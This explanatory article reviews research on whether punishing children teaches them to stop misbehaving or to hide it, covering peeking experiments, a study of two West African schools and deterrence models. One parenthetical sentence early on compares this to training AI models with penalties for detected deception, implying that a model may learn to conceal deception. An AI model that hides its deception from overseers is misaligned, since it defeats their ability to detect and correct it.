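# Does punishment teach children to stop misbehaving or to hide it?

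## What punishment can teach: stopping, hiding or accepting the rule

In the study of child development, punishment is an unpleasant consequence that an adult imposes on a child for breaking a rule, such as a scolding, the loss of an outing, an hour alone or a slap. Adults usually punish to change what the child does next. Counting how often the child misbehaves afterwards is an unreliable way to judge whether a punishment worked, because adults can count only the misbehaviour they notice. A parent in the next room may find it hard to tell whether a child has given up a forbidden act or learned to hide it.

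A boy whose mother punishes him for taking biscuits from a tin may desist, which means giving up the forbidden behaviour even when nobody is watching. He may instead keep taking them, but wait until she is in the garden and deny it when she asks. This is concealment, which means hiding a forbidden act through lying, secrecy or timing. Or he may come to think it unfair to eat what belongs to the whole family, and leave the tin alone for that reason. Psychologists call this internalisation, which means accepting a rule as one's own and keeping it without reward, threat or supervision.

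While his mother is in the kitchen, the boy behaves the same way whether he has stopped taking biscuits, learned to hide it or accepted the rule. Only what he does when he is alone with the tin can show the difference. Even then, he may leave the biscuits alone because he believes his mother counts them. To distinguish that fear from internalisation, an observer has to see what he does once he thinks the threat has passed. A parent's report that he has been good all week cannot show which of these has happened.

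Most penalties in family life are detection-contingent, which is to say that they follow only when somebody notices the misbehaviour. A boy who raids the tin ten times and gets caught twice has had two lessons against taking biscuits and eight in how to take them safely. (Engineers who train AI models with penalties for deceptive answers face a similar difficulty, since they too can penalise only the deception they notice.)

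How adults respond when they discover misbehaviour may also affect which lesson the child learns. Power assertion is discipline by force, threat or loss of privileges. Induction is discipline by explaining why an act is wrong, especially how it affects others. Psychologists have long asked whether induction does more than power assertion to help children internalise rules.

### A simple model of the choice

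Economists have a simple model of penalties that is useful here, although it isn't a description of children. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of his time and resources. On this view, offenders need not have unusual motives, but they differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose. The state can increase what they stand to lose by convicting more offenders or by punishing each one more harshly.

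Suppose a forbidden act is worth g to a child, p is the probability that an adult finds out, and c is how bad the penalty would be for the child. The expected value of misbehaving is g − pc, so misbehaving is worthwhile for the child if g is greater than pc.

Suppose, for illustration, that the gain from misbehaving is g = 1, the penalty is c = 4 and the probability of discovery is p = 0.5. The expected value of misbehaving is 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so a child who calculates this way stops. If the child can cut the probability of discovery to 0.1 by firmly denying it, the expected value rises to 1 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.6, and misbehaving becomes worthwhile again as long as the child lies. The parent might respond by tripling the penalty to c = 12. The expected value, even with the lie, is then 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.2, which is just low enough for the child to stop again.

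The harsher penalty seems to work better, but it also gives a child who has already taken the biscuit more reason to lie. His gain, g, is the same whatever he says. With the milder penalty, he expects to lose 2 if he leaves discovery to chance and 0.4 if he lies, so lying reduces his expected loss by 1.6. With the harsher penalty, the expected losses are 6 and 1.2, so lying reduces his expected loss by 4.8.

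| Cost of the penalty (c) | Value of misbehaving without a lie | Value of misbehaving with a lie | What the lie is worth after the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | +0.6 | 1.6 |
| 12 | −5 | −0.2 | 4.8 |

A harsher penalty therefore gives a child more reason to stop misbehaving and also more reason to lie. If q is the probability of discovery after a lie, the lie is worth (p − q)c, which grows in proportion to the penalty. When the mother asks outright, an honest answer makes discovery certain, so the value of lying rises to 3.6 with the milder penalty and 10.8 with the harsher one. The restored obedience is also not very secure, because a child who gets a little better at lying, and brings q down to 0.05, gains on balance from misbehaving even at c = 12.

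Legal scholars have described the same problem in adults. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, complained that theorists of law enforcement had written a great deal about how the state catches offenders and very little about how offenders avoid being caught. His "detection avoidance principle" is that a penalty discourages a violation but also encourages those who still commit it to put more effort into hiding it. His examples were securities fraud and shredded documents, but his reasoning does not depend on the offender's age.

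Sanchirico doubted that punishing the lie as well does much good, because a penalty for covering up also gives people a reason to hide the cover-up better. The added penalty must also be large if the parent rarely catches lies. At c = 12 and q = 0.1, the lie is worth 4.8 to the child. If each failed lie brings an extra penalty d, the expected extra penalty is 0.1 × d, so d must exceed 48, four times the penalty for the original offence, to make lying not worthwhile. If the parent caught enough lies to raise q to 0.4, any d above 3 would be enough. Catching more lies also makes the lie itself worth less, whereas a harsher penalty for the offence makes it worth more. Sanchirico recommended something similar for the law: procedures that exploit the limits of people's thinking and make a cover-up hard to keep going, as a well-chosen follow-up question does with a five-year-old.

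The model leaves out fear, attachment and guilt, which many parents would put first. Fear can make a child deny everything before he has weighed the consequences. A child who loves his mother may dread her disappointment more than the penalty, and may confess or lie because of it. Guilt would work differently, because the child would feel it whether or not anybody found out, and lying couldn't reduce it. If the guilt from misbehaving would be greater than g, the child desists even at p = 0, which is roughly what internalisation would look like in this model.

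The model also assumes that children think ahead. A penalty can deter a child only if he thinks of it before acting, and to be deterred even when he could lie, he must also consider whether the lie would work. Young children often act on impulse and think of the penalty only afterwards, when a harsher one can only make lying more attractive. In their review of earlier work in *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues (2022) explain that school-age children begin to weigh costs against benefits, and may cheat at a game but decline to lie about it when the lie would be easy to expose.

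### The temptation-resistance task

Researchers usually use the temptation-resistance task to study what children do when they believe nobody is watching. An adult tells a child not to look at or touch something, leaves the child alone with it while a camera records, and then often asks what happened.

Sai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children*, used a typical version of the peeking test with five- and six-year-olds at a kindergarten in eastern China. Each child sat facing away from a table and tried to name toys from their sounds, such as a miaow for a toy cat, with a prize for three correct guesses. Before the third toy, the experimenter said she had to fetch a storybook and told the child not to look round. She put the toy on the table and played unrelated music, so the child could hardly name the toy without peeking. A hidden camera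 recorded the next minute. The experimenter then came back, covered the toy with a cloth, read a story, and asked whether the child had peeked and what the toy was.

The task can measure whether a child looks at the toy, whether a child who looked lies about it, and whether a child who lied keeps the lie going. Asking the child what the toy is tests the third. A child who claims not to have looked shouldn't know, and so must feign ignorance or invent a reason for a correct guess. This lie maintenance, which researchers call semantic leakage control, means keeping later answers consistent with the first lie. Trum, writing for McGill University's newspaper, gives the example of a child who fails to do this. The child denies having looked, guesses that the toy is a red dog and, when asked why, replies, "Because I saw it!"

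Older children recognize guessing games as a setup, so researchers give them quizzes. In *Lying in the Elementary School Years*, Talwar, Gordon and Lee (2007) left 172 children aged six to eleven alone with the answer to a trivia question, and half of them peeked.

Two features of the task limit what it can show. Only a child who peeks can lie about peeking, so rates of lying refer only to the peekers, and a group of very obedient children may include few of them. The experimenter also normally punishes nobody, so the task shows whether children break the rule and hide it, but not how punishment affects either behavior. To study that, researchers must vary the threat of punishment or compare children with different experiences of discipline. Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee made such a comparison in two West African schools, one of which beat its pupils.

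The Chinese experiment used stories, a mild way of varying what the child has in mind. All 108 children in the analysis had peeked. Three of the 36 who then heard a story unrelated to honesty confessed, compared with five of the 36 who heard about a boy whose father punished him for lying, a difference well within chance. Among the 36 who heard about a boy whose uncle praised him for owning up, 13 confessed. Sai and colleagues suggest that the story of the punished liar failed because children still feared trouble if they told the truth about peeking. In the model's terms, it made the consequences of a failed lie worse without making those of confessing any better. The groups were small, though, and in an earlier Romanian experiment neither kind of story produced more confessions.

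### How lying normally develops

Most children who peek lie about it by the time they start school, whatever their parents do. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* (Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in earlier studies, typically 20 to 30 per cent of children who peeked denied it at two, about 50 to 60 per cent at four, and more than 80 per cent after five.

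The youngest children's denials may not be true lies. A lie is an attempt to make somebody believe something false, and before about age four most children fail tests of whether they understand that another person can hold a false belief. In the standard test, the child knows where an object is and has to say where somebody who didn't see it moved will look for it. Researchers call the wider ability to reason about what others think, want and know theory of mind. They disagree about when it first appears. *Meta-analysis of theory-of-mind development* (2001) pooled 178 studies because some experimenters had found that three-year-olds understand false beliefs and others had not.

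Białecka-Pikul and colleagues gave the task to 252 Polish children aged two and a half, using a box with slots that the child could look through. Only 35 per cent peeked, compared with 80 per cent of the two- and three-year-olds in a study by Angela Evans and Kang Lee, which Jarrett (2013) described for a general audience in *Lying is common at age two, becomes the norm by three*. The Polish team counted 24 of their 89 peekers, or 27 per cent, as liars. Twelve of the 24 said "no" when the experimenter asked whether they had peeked, and the other twelve said nothing and then claimed not to know what was in the box. The 89 include 28 children whom the experimenter never questioned because the toy was already in plain view.

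Of the 163 children who obeyed and did not peek, 65 said that they had peeked. Only 25 children truthfully said that they had peeked, so most "yes" answers were false. The researchers think the 65 were simply inclined to agree with an adult. If so, children of this age may say "no" with just as little thought, and it would be a mistake to treat either answer as a decision about honesty.

Impulse control better explained who peeked. At age two, the same children had waited up to 90 seconds for a snack under a clear cup. Those who later did not peek had waited 73 seconds on average, compared with 47 for those who did. Among the peekers, those who lied and those who confessed did not differ in self-control. However, the Polish comparison included about 40 children, and earlier studies of toddlers had found that liars had more self-control.

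From age four, children's lies look more deliberate but are still often easy to detect. Talwar and Lee (2008), in *Social and Cognitive Correlates of Children's Lying Behavior*, tested children aged three to eight and found that most peeked at the toy, most of those who peeked lied about it, and what they said next often gave them away. Most liars aged five and under blurt out the toy's name, as do about half of those aged six and seven. To avoid this mistake, a child has to realize that the adult will believe the child could know the name only by looking. This is a belief about a belief, which psychologists call a second-order belief. Prodan and colleagues report that understanding such beliefs is associated with maintaining a lie, while the simpler understanding of false belief is associated with telling one in the first place.

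Children with a more developed theory of mind tend to lie more, but the connection is weak. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, combined 81 studies with 7,826 children between two and fourteen and found a correlation of 0.23, which means that differences in theory of mind account for about 5 per cent of the differences in lying. Theory of mind helps make lying possible, but who lies, and when, depends mostly on other causes, which may include discipline.

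An ordinary lie about a forbidden toy is therefore poor evidence of bad character. Researchers worry about a different kind of lying. Decrop, Rodgers and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways to honesty*, followed 1,354 people between the ages of 14 and 26 and looked at lying that was excessive, impulsive, done for fun or without any clear motive. It persisted more in those with hostile parents and antisocial friends, though this correlation cannot show that the hostility caused the lying. A five-year-old who denies having peeked at a toy has a clear motive, and the same lie is common at his age. Blaming a harsh school or a strict home for children's lies requires evidence that the children lie more, or more skilfully, than others of the same age under milder discipline.

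## Lying in two West African schools, one of which beat its pupils

Researchers cannot ethically assign small children to a school that beats them, so Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee studied children whose parents had already chosen their schools. They gave the same temptation-resistance task to 84 three- and four-year-olds at two private schools in one neighbourhood of a West African country. Only one of the schools beat its pupils. In the subtitle of their 2011 paper, *A Punitive Environment Fosters Children's Dishonesty*, they called the study a natural experiment, meaning that circumstances rather than the researchers determined which child got which treatment.

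### The schools and the game

The University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011) reports that teachers at the harsher school routinely beat pupils with a stick, slapped them on the head and pinched them in front of others. The offences ranged from forgetting a pencil to disrupting a class. Teachers at the milder school used scolding and time-outs, and sent pupils to the principal for a further reprimand after more serious offences. The country had a long history of beating in schools and had banned it in public schools but not in private ones, according to HuffPost.

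A three-year-old doesn't choose to forget a pencil. Where teachers beat children for accidents as well as for disobedience, a child can't avoid the stick just by resolving to behave, and hiding the mistake may be his only defence. Because the beatings were public, each child could also see what happened to others who got caught. A school that hit children rarely, in private and only for deliberate offences might have a different effect, but this study didn't examine one.

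The experimenter was a woman born and raised in the area, so the children were not reacting to a foreigner. She tested each child alone using the usual task, a guessing game with a toy hidden behind the child's back.

### What the children did

Most children in both schools peeked. Carol Church, writing for the University of Florida, reports that 94 per cent of peekers at the harsher school denied it, compared with 54 per cent at the milder one. HuffPost reports that about 30 per cent of the liars at the harsher school then named the toy, giving themselves away, compared with about 70 per cent at the milder school. The rest kept up the lie by claiming not to know or by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

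Multiplying these rates gives a rough picture of what became of every 100 children who peeked.

| Of every 100 peekers | Harsher school | Milder school |
|---|---|---|
| Confessed | 6 | 46 |
| Lied, then named the toy | 28 | 38 |
| Lied and did not name the toy | 66 | 16 |

An adult who had no camera and relied on confessions and slips of the tongue would have caught 34 of the 100 peekers at the harsher school and 84 of the 100 at the milder one. The beaten children would have looked much better behaved to that adult.

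The difference in lying is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if only 25 children had peeked at each school, a gap as wide as 94% to 54% would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The difference in lying skill is based on fewer children, because only just over half the peekers at the milder school lied. If the two schools supplied equal numbers of children, the milder one had at most about 23 liars.

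The two groups of liars also differ somewhat. Nearly every peeker at the harsher school lied, including children who were bad at it, while 46 of the milder school's 100 peekers confessed. Perhaps the shrewder children at the milder school confessed because they saw that a lie would fail, which would leave the clumsy liars behind and make the school look worse at lying than it was. The table shows that even if all 46 could have hidden the toy's name, 62 of the milder school's peekers would have been capable of it, compared with 66 to 72 at the harsher school. So selection could explain most of the gap in skill, but only if practically every child who confessed was a capable liar, which is very unlikely at age three or four.

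### Why the peeking matters

Most of these children peeked once the adult had gone. Fewer should have done so if the beatings had taught them to stop misbehaving. A harsher penalty has two effects in the economic model, but only the stronger reason to lie is visible here, as one would expect of children who act on impulse.

The beatings may still have prevented some misbehaviour, because the experiment could have missed a real but moderate effect on obedience. Trum reports that in Talwar's laboratory studies, 82 per cent of children look at the toy within ten seconds of being left alone. When nearly every child peeks, it is hard to tell whether one group resists better than another. The numbers are also small. If 42 children from each school took part, and 80 per cent peeked at one school and 65 per cent at the other, a gap of that size would turn up by chance about one time in eight.

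Nobody had beaten these children for looking at a toy, so the task shows whether a harsh school produced general obedience to an unfamiliar adult who had left the room. The school's pupils may well have sat more quietly in class or remembered their pencils more often, but the study did not measure either.

### Four-year-olds who lied like seven-year-olds

Talwar and Lee did not expect the children at the harsher school to lie so well. According to figures collected by PsyPost, the share of liars who blurt out the toy's name is about 80 per cent at three and four, 70 per cent at five, and half at six and seven. The milder school's 70 per cent is therefore close to normal for the age, and so is its rate of lying. The children at the harsher school were unusual because they concealed their lies at least as well as children three years older.

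The older children came from other studies, done in other places, so the comparison is rough. Talwar and Lee still found the result surprising because, in their reading, earlier research had consistently linked punitive surroundings to slower cognitive development. Lee's explanation in the Toronto release is that such a school may motivate children to "come up with any strategies that will help them survive". On this view, the children had become good at lying because they needed to, not because they were more advanced in general.

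Fear may explain some of that apparent skill. A frightened child who mumbles that he doesn't know what the toy was can keep the lie going without working out what the adult will infer. Practice could have a similar effect, since a child who was once beaten after giving himself away may learn to say nothing about things he shouldn't know, without understanding why it helps. A deliberately wrong answer is harder to explain by fear alone, because the child has to think of another toy to name.

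### Self-control in the same kind of schools

Talwar and Lee also worked with Stephanie Carlson on a companion study, *Effects of a punitive environment on children's executive functioning*, which appeared a few months before the lying study. Executive function is the set of abilities that let a person plan, hold back an impulse and switch from one rule to another. The study covered 63 children aged three to six who were in kindergarten or first grade at two West African private schools. The descriptions of the schools' discipline match those in the lying study almost word for word.

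The children had to wait for a better reward, hold back from a gift, and sort cards by one feature, such as colour, before switching to another, such as shape. Each of the three tasks had a "cool" version and a "hot" one, which involved the children's feelings or wishes more and was harder. Kindergarten children at the two schools did about equally well after the researchers adjusted for vocabulary. First graders at the harsher school did significantly worse than those at the other school.

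The kindergarten result fits the peeking result. Waiting for a gift is much like not turning round to look at a toy, and the youngest pupils at the harsher school were not noticeably better at either than those at the other school. The results don't show that the skilled liars had poor self-control, because those children were three and four years old and the deficit appeared only among first-graders.

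Talwar interprets the results, in McGill University's *Spare the rod and develop the child* (2011), to mean that beating may do no harm in the short term but fails to support self-control if adults rely on it over time. The gap between the schools was absent in kindergarten and present a year or so later, as we would expect if harm accumulated slowly. This also counts against the idea that the milder school attracted more self-controlled children from the start. But the researchers compared different children in the two grades instead of following the same ones, and with 63 children across two schools and two grades, each group had only about 16. A first-grade teacher who was good at teaching children to wait could also have produced the same pattern.

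Larger studies of spanking at home weakly support the same conclusion. *Spanking predicts lower cognitive skills in children, study finds* (Dolan, 2023) describes an analysis of more than 12,000 children in which those who were spanked tended to have weaker inhibitory control and less flexible thinking. Parenting Science describes an analysis, possibly of the same data, that weighted the spanked and unspanked children so that they matched at age five on executive function, behaviour problems and warmth at home. The spanked children scored slightly lower at age six.

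Strictness without beating may have different effects. The Psychologist reports that Bettina Lamm and her colleagues gave a waiting task to four-year-olds from Nso farming families in rural Cameroon and to 125 from middle-class German cities. The Cameroonian children did far better, and their success seemed to be tied to a strict, hierarchical upbringing. Cameroonian farms and German cities differ in many ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about cause, but it is still a reason not to generalize the first-grade result to all strict adults.

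### What a comparison of two schools can show

Talwar and Lee found that pupils at the harsher school lied more, and more skilfully, than pupils at the other. But the schools differed in their teachers, their pupils and no doubt much else besides discipline, and any of these differences could affect a whole school. For example, if older pupils at the harsher school taught younger ones never to admit anything, every child tested there might be affected. The study's design therefore can't establish Lee's claim, in the Toronto release, that corporal punishment clearly does not reduce children's tendency to lie and improves their skill at it.

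Testing more children at the same two schools would not solve this. Suppose, for illustration, that rates of lying vary from school to school with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to discipline. Roughly one in seventeen randomly chosen pairs of schools would then differ by 40 points or more. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would be about one pair in two hundred. Two schools are too few to show which figure is closer to the truth. The gap is large enough that coincidence seems unlikely, but the usual significance test makes it seem less likely than it is, because the test treats each child as a separate piece of evidence.

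Parents also chose the schools. Some may have picked the harsher one because their child was already difficult or untruthful, in which case the lying came before the beatings. Research on Singaporean families published by the National University of Singapore (NUS, 2026) offers some evidence that adults react this way. Deception at eight predicted harsher punishment at nine, though harsh punishment at seven also predicted more deception at eight.

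Talwar and Lee could answer part of this objection. Both schools were private and drew on the same neighbourhood, and the parents in the companion study were largely civil servants, professionals and merchants. Parents at the two schools approved of physical punishment equally, which makes it less likely that the harsher school drew its pupils from harsher homes. But parents who told a researcher they approved of punishment may not have hit their children, and the 63 families in the companion study were not necessarily those of the 84 children who played the guessing game. If parents did act on their views, many pupils of the milder school were being hit at home. The guessing-game study would then have compared children hit at home and at school with children hit only at home, and might understate the effect of a wholly mild upbringing.

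A difference in ability is a less likely explanation. The blog post *Punitive environments encourage children to tell lies* (2018) reports that children at the two schools scored similarly on cognitive tests. It is a weak source, but the companion study also found no gap in executive function among the younger pupils.

The experimenter had no stick and punished nobody. Church reports that the researchers attributed the lies to a learned fear of beatings. If they were right, the children must either have carried that fear over to a stranger or have expected her to tell their teacher. Children who expected her to tell were making a sensible guess about a penalty, while those who carried the fear over had acquired a habit of lying even when no penalty was coming. A promise not to tell should bring out the truth from a child who is guessing, but may do nothing for a child with the habit. The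 children may also have differed in how much they trusted unfamiliar adults before the game began, for reasons unrelated to the stick.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison in a second pair of schools, and other researchers can't return to the original ones because Talwar and Lee kept the location confidential. The Singaporean research followed families rather than schools. McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn’t work* describes a later experiment in which Talwar directly varied the threat of punishment for 372 children. Neither study tested what daily beatings at school do to a three-year-old. Researchers might be able to test this if a country that had outlawed beating in its public schools extended the law to private ones. They could give the guessing game to new pupils at the same schools before and after the change, so most other differences between schools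 wouldn't affect the comparison.

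## Whether expected punishment makes children lie: experiments and family studies

*The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (Talwar, Arruda and Yachison, 2015) describes an experiment, unlike the study of the two West African schools, where Victoria Talwar had no control over how the schools treated their pupils. The researchers gave the peeking test to 372 children aged four to eight and varied what the experimenter said on returning to the room, just before the child answered a question. McGill University reports that 251 of the children had peeked and that 167 of those (66.5 per cent) denied it.

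The children heard the threat after they had already peeked or resisted, so it could affect only whether they admitted peeking. The experiment therefore tests concealment and can't show whether the same threat, made earlier, would have kept children from peeking.

### A threat and two appeals

The experimenter told some children that they would be in trouble if they had peeked, and told others that it did not matter. In both cases, the experimenter asked some children right away whether they had peeked, and first appealed to the rest to be honest. The appeal was either external, with the experimenter promising to be pleased if the child told the truth, or internal, with the experimenter saying that telling the truth was right and would make the child feel good. This made six groups, with an average of about 42 peekers in each.

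Two accounts for general readers give slightly different lying rates for these groups. In each cell below, the first figure comes from Jones (2015), *How to get kids to tell the truth?*, and the rounded figure in brackets comes from The Conversation. The rounded figures deserve less weight because The Conversation article also gives 67.5 per cent as the share of children who lied, when that was the share who peeked.

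| What the experimenter added | Peekers who lied, no punishment expected | Peekers who lied, punishment expected |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | over 85% (over 80%) | no figure (over 80%) |
| External appeal | 35% (about 50%) | 60% (about 50%) |
| Internal appeal | 45% (about 40%) | 86% (about 80%) |

If each of the six groups had the same number of children who peeked, the overall lying rate of 66.5 per cent implies that the missing rate, for threatened children who heard no appeal, was about 88 per cent.

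Without an appeal, most children lied whether or not the experimenter threatened them. Threats could still make children more likely to lie, but an increase would be hard to detect when more than 85 per cent lie anyway.

It is more surprising that the assurance of no trouble did so little by itself, because in the economic model a child who faces no penalty gains nothing by lying. Perhaps the children did not believe the experimenter, or perhaps confessing is unpleasant even without a penalty, for example because it is embarrassing. Let s be that unpleasantness and b the good the child expects from being honest. Lying is then worth (1 − q)(c + s) − b, where q is again the probability of discovery after a lie. Waiving the penalty reduces c to zero, but if b is also close to zero, embarrassment is enough to make the lie worthwhile. An appeal raises b, but it has to raise b further to prevent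 a lie when a threat has raised c.

The internal appeal, which called on children's conscience, fits this account well, because the threat of punishment made it almost useless. On Jones's figures, 86 per cent of the children who heard the appeal lied when they expected punishment, compared with 45 per cent when they did not. With about 42 peekers in each group, the true gap is probably between 23 and 59 percentage points. Talwar, Arruda and Yachison single out this contrast and one other in summarising their results.

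It is less clear whether the threat also weakened the external appeal. Jones's figures suggest that it did, while The Conversation's show no difference. Brenneman (2014), in *You Want Students to Tell the Truth?*, reports that the external appeal was the only one that still promoted honesty when children expected punishment. The researchers attribute this to young children caring most about pleasing adults. A child might also reason that a pleased adult will punish less, which the internal appeal gives no reason to expect.

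McGill University reports that the younger children responded more to the wish to please, and the older ones more to the idea that honesty is right, which the researchers took as a sign of internalisation. But the older children also lied more and were better at keeping up their lies. (Jones says they lied less, which contradicts the researchers' own summary.) Apparently a child can accept that honesty is right and still lie to a stranger about a toy. According to Brenneman, the researchers also suggested that an appeal may work only before the child has answered, because a child who has already lied tends to stick to the lie. Most of the children came from white, middle- or upper-income families.

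McGill's headline, "Punishing kids for lying just doesn't work", goes further than the experiment's findings. The experimenter punished nobody. In The Conversation's quotation, the threat was of trouble for peeking, though Jones describes it as trouble for lying. The researchers' advice also concerned punishment for the offence itself. The experiment did not test what happens when a parent punishes lies but forgives whatever a child confesses to.

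### Stories of honest boys and punished liars

Experiments with moral stories come a little closer to that parent's method, because children hear what happens to liars. Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014), in *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, gave the peeking test to 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. Before asking about the toy, the experimenter read each child one of four stories. Pinocchio's nose grows when he lies, and a wolf eats the boy who cried wolf. George Washington admits to cutting down his father's cherry tree, and his father praises him. The fourth story, about the tortoise and the hare, served as the comparison because it isn't about honesty.

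The researchers had expected all three moral stories to make children more honest, and thought the one in which a wolf kills the boy might affect the older children most. Only the George Washington story made a significant difference. Among the 198 children who peeked, the odds of confessing were 3.13 times as high after that story as after the unrelated tortoise story, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.42 to 6.92. Lee and colleagues describe this as children being three times less likely to lie, which overstates the effect. According to Sai and colleagues, about 30 per cent confessed after the tortoise story and 50 per cent after the George Washington story, so lying fell from roughly 70 per cent to 50 per cent.

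The children may have found wooden puppets and shepherd boys remote from their lives, a possibility Lee raised with Inside Science. A second experiment partly addresses this. Lee and colleagues rewrote the cherry tree story so that George lies, his father finds out, and George loses his axe. The 60 children who heard this version did not confess significantly more often than those who heard the tortoise story.

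In the rewritten version, the experimenter may have asked children to be like a boy who had just lied. The experimenter in the original experiment asked them to be like George Washington, and Lee and colleagues describe the new procedure as otherwise identical. They also compared each version with the tortoise story, but comparing the praise and punishment versions with each other would be more informative.

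The Chinese experiment described earlier made that comparison, and the odds of confessing were 3.5 times as high after the story of the praised boy as after the story of the punished liar, though the confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 11. The experimenter didn't tell the children to imitate anybody, so the difference doesn't depend on that instruction. But stories of praise don't always work. Besides the null result in Romania, Sai and colleagues cite a study in Singapore in which such a story made three- and four-year-olds more honest but had no effect on five- and six-year-olds.

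Appealing to a child's wish to please an adult also doesn't work everywhere. In a second Chinese experiment, the experimenter said only that she would be happy if the child told the truth, and 5 of the 35 peekers confessed. In Talwar's experiment, between 40 and 65 per cent confessed after the same kind of appeal. When the Chinese experimenter read the story of the praised boy before making the appeal, 13 of 35 confessed, about the same proportion as with the story alone. The Chinese rates may be lower partly because she never told the children that peeking did not matter. Even so, the difference between the two countries is too large to assume that Talwar's percentages apply to children in general.

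Later work has focused on what makes children honest. McGill University's *Victoria Talwar, ECP, Publishes Paper in Developmental Psychology* describes a test of four techniques, none of which involved punishment: telling children moral stories, having them promise to tell the truth, telling them about the benefits of honesty, and using a mirror to make them more self-aware. The mirror helped preschool children, and promises helped seven- and eight-year-olds. Seeing someone tell the truth and benefit from it reduced lying at every age.

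Angela Evans, who led that research, nevertheless says in Medical Xpress' *Research provides tips to reduce children's lying* (2024) that earlier studies found that punishing lies makes children lie more, because they fear getting into trouble. The experiments described here support the narrower claims that a threat of trouble for peeking can cancel the effect of an appeal to conscience, and that a story about a punished liar does little or nothing to make children confess. Neither result shows that children lie more over time when their parents punish them for lying.

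### Families followed over time

Researchers have to follow families to learn whether years of harsh punishment at home make children less honest, because an experimenter's threat lasts a few minutes and comes from a stranger.

Liwen Yu, Xiao Pan Ding and Ryan Hong followed 302 Singaporean families while their children were aged seven to nine. Their paper, *Longitudinal associations between parental negative control and children's deceptive behavior* (2025), distinguishes harsh punishment, such as slapping and spanking, from other discipline and from ignoring the child. According to the National University of Singapore, only harsh punishment predicted a rise in lying and cheating.

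Yu and her colleagues think fear of punishment only partly explains why children lie. Children under harsher control more often held beliefs such as "I shouldn't make mistakes", and children who held those beliefs tended to deceive more. On this account, a child lies about a bad mark partly to avoid punishment and partly because he cannot bear having got one. A parent who stopped hitting but kept demanding perfection might therefore see little reduction in lying.

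Yu and Ding also worked with 479 families from a Singaporean study that follows children from birth. When the children were four and a half, their mothers rated how authoritarian both parents were. At six, the children played a dart game in which they could cheat. NUS reports that 61 per cent cheated, and that children with stricter fathers were more likely to do so. These children had also been more self-critical in a drawing task.

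The dart game measures cheating, so it bears on whether strictness teaches children to stop misbehaving. If anything, children with stricter fathers seem to have learned this less well. But authoritarian parenting, as Ding describes it, combines harsh discipline with high control, little warmth and few explanations, so the result can't show which of these matters. The study also relied on mothers' descriptions of how strict the fathers were.

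NUS gives the direction of these links but not their size, and a statistically significant link can still be very weak. In a sample of 302, a correlation of about 0.11 passes the usual significance test, but it accounts for little more than 1 per cent of the differences between children. With 479 families, the threshold is about 0.09. Harsh punishment may have had a much larger effect than this, but the word "significantly" doesn't show that it did.

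*Cross-sectional and longitudinal influence of parenting practices on children's antisocial lie-telling* (Carl and Bussey, 2025), an Australian study, found only partial evidence of a similar link. Carl and Bussey observed whether children aged 3 to 15 lied to cover up something they had done. Children whose parents endorsed harsh punishment were more likely to lie at the first measurement, but no more likely a year later. Warm and supportive parenting was associated with less lying a year later, but not at the first measurement. Carl and Bussey tested the children in two situations and found these links in only one.

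Harsh punishment may work like the experimenter's threat, making a lie attractive for as long as a child expects to be hit, while warmth changes the child more slowly. That would fit both halves of the result, but the result could also be due to chance. Two kinds of parenting, two points in time and two situations give eight possible links. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, at least one would still come out significant about a third of the time. In addition, the parents reported what they approved of, which may differ from what they did.

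### When the lying comes first

In the Singaporean study of older children, deception at eight predicted harsher punishment at nine. A girl might often lie about her homework, for example, and her parents might gradually find out, lose patience with milder penalties, and start to slap her. A researcher who visits only when she is nine will see both the lying and the hitting, and may conclude that the hitting made her a liar, but can't tell from one visit which came first. Carl and Bussey's link with harsh punishment has the same problem, since it appeared only at a single point in time.

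Measuring the same children each year helps because researchers can test whether children who are punished harshly at seven lie more at eight than their lying at seven would predict. But it doesn't rule out other causes. An impulsive boy breaks more rules, so he is punished more and has more to lie about, and both may increase as school becomes more demanding. A father who loses his job may hit his son more and also make the boy more anxious about mistakes.

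Both effects can also be real at once. Children's lies would then lead parents to punish more harshly, and harsher punishment would lead children to lie more, which NUS calls a troubling cycle. Suppose each effect is small, so that one extra unit of punishment adds 0.1 units of lying a year later, and one extra unit of lying adds 0.1 units of punishment the year after that. One extra unit of punishment would then add only 0.01 units of punishment two years later, so the cycle would fade quickly. It would keep growing on its own only if the product of the two effects were greater than one, and nothing in the Singaporean results suggests effects that strong.

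The press release makes two incompatible claims about cause. It says that harsh punishment increases children's lying, but also that strict parenting does not directly cause dishonesty and instead changes how children see themselves, which then leads them to lie. The second claim is also causal, because if strictness changes a child's view of himself and that view makes him lie, then strictness indirectly causes lying. The studies show which measurements predict which others. To establish cause, researchers would have to change how parents punish, for instance by offering parenting classes to randomly chosen families, and then see whether the children lie less.

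Who reports the lies can also bias the results. Most research linking lies to behaviour problems relies on parents, teachers or clinicians, and *An experimental investigation of association between children's lying and behavior problems* warns that their feelings about a child may affect what they report. For example, a mother who sees her son as a troublemaker may hit him more and also suspect him of lying more often. In the study by Decrop and colleagues, young people who had all faced serious criminal charges rated both their parents' hostility and their own lying, so a generally bitter outlook could raise both scores. Hidden cameras avoid this problem, which is a good reason to give extra weight to studies that use them.

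### Lax parents, and studies that found nothing

Studies have linked children's lying to lax parenting as well as harsh parenting. In *The Role of Parenting Practices in Children's Antisocial Lying*, Górriz Eguaras and Ibabe Erostarbe (2021) reviewed 13 studies, two of which linked aggressive discipline with more lying. Magda Stouthamer-Loeber and Rolf Loeber found in 1986 that children lied more when their parents supervised and disciplined them little. Among 1,678 Chilean teenagers, those whose mothers knew more about their lives were less likely to lie (odds ratio 0.78).

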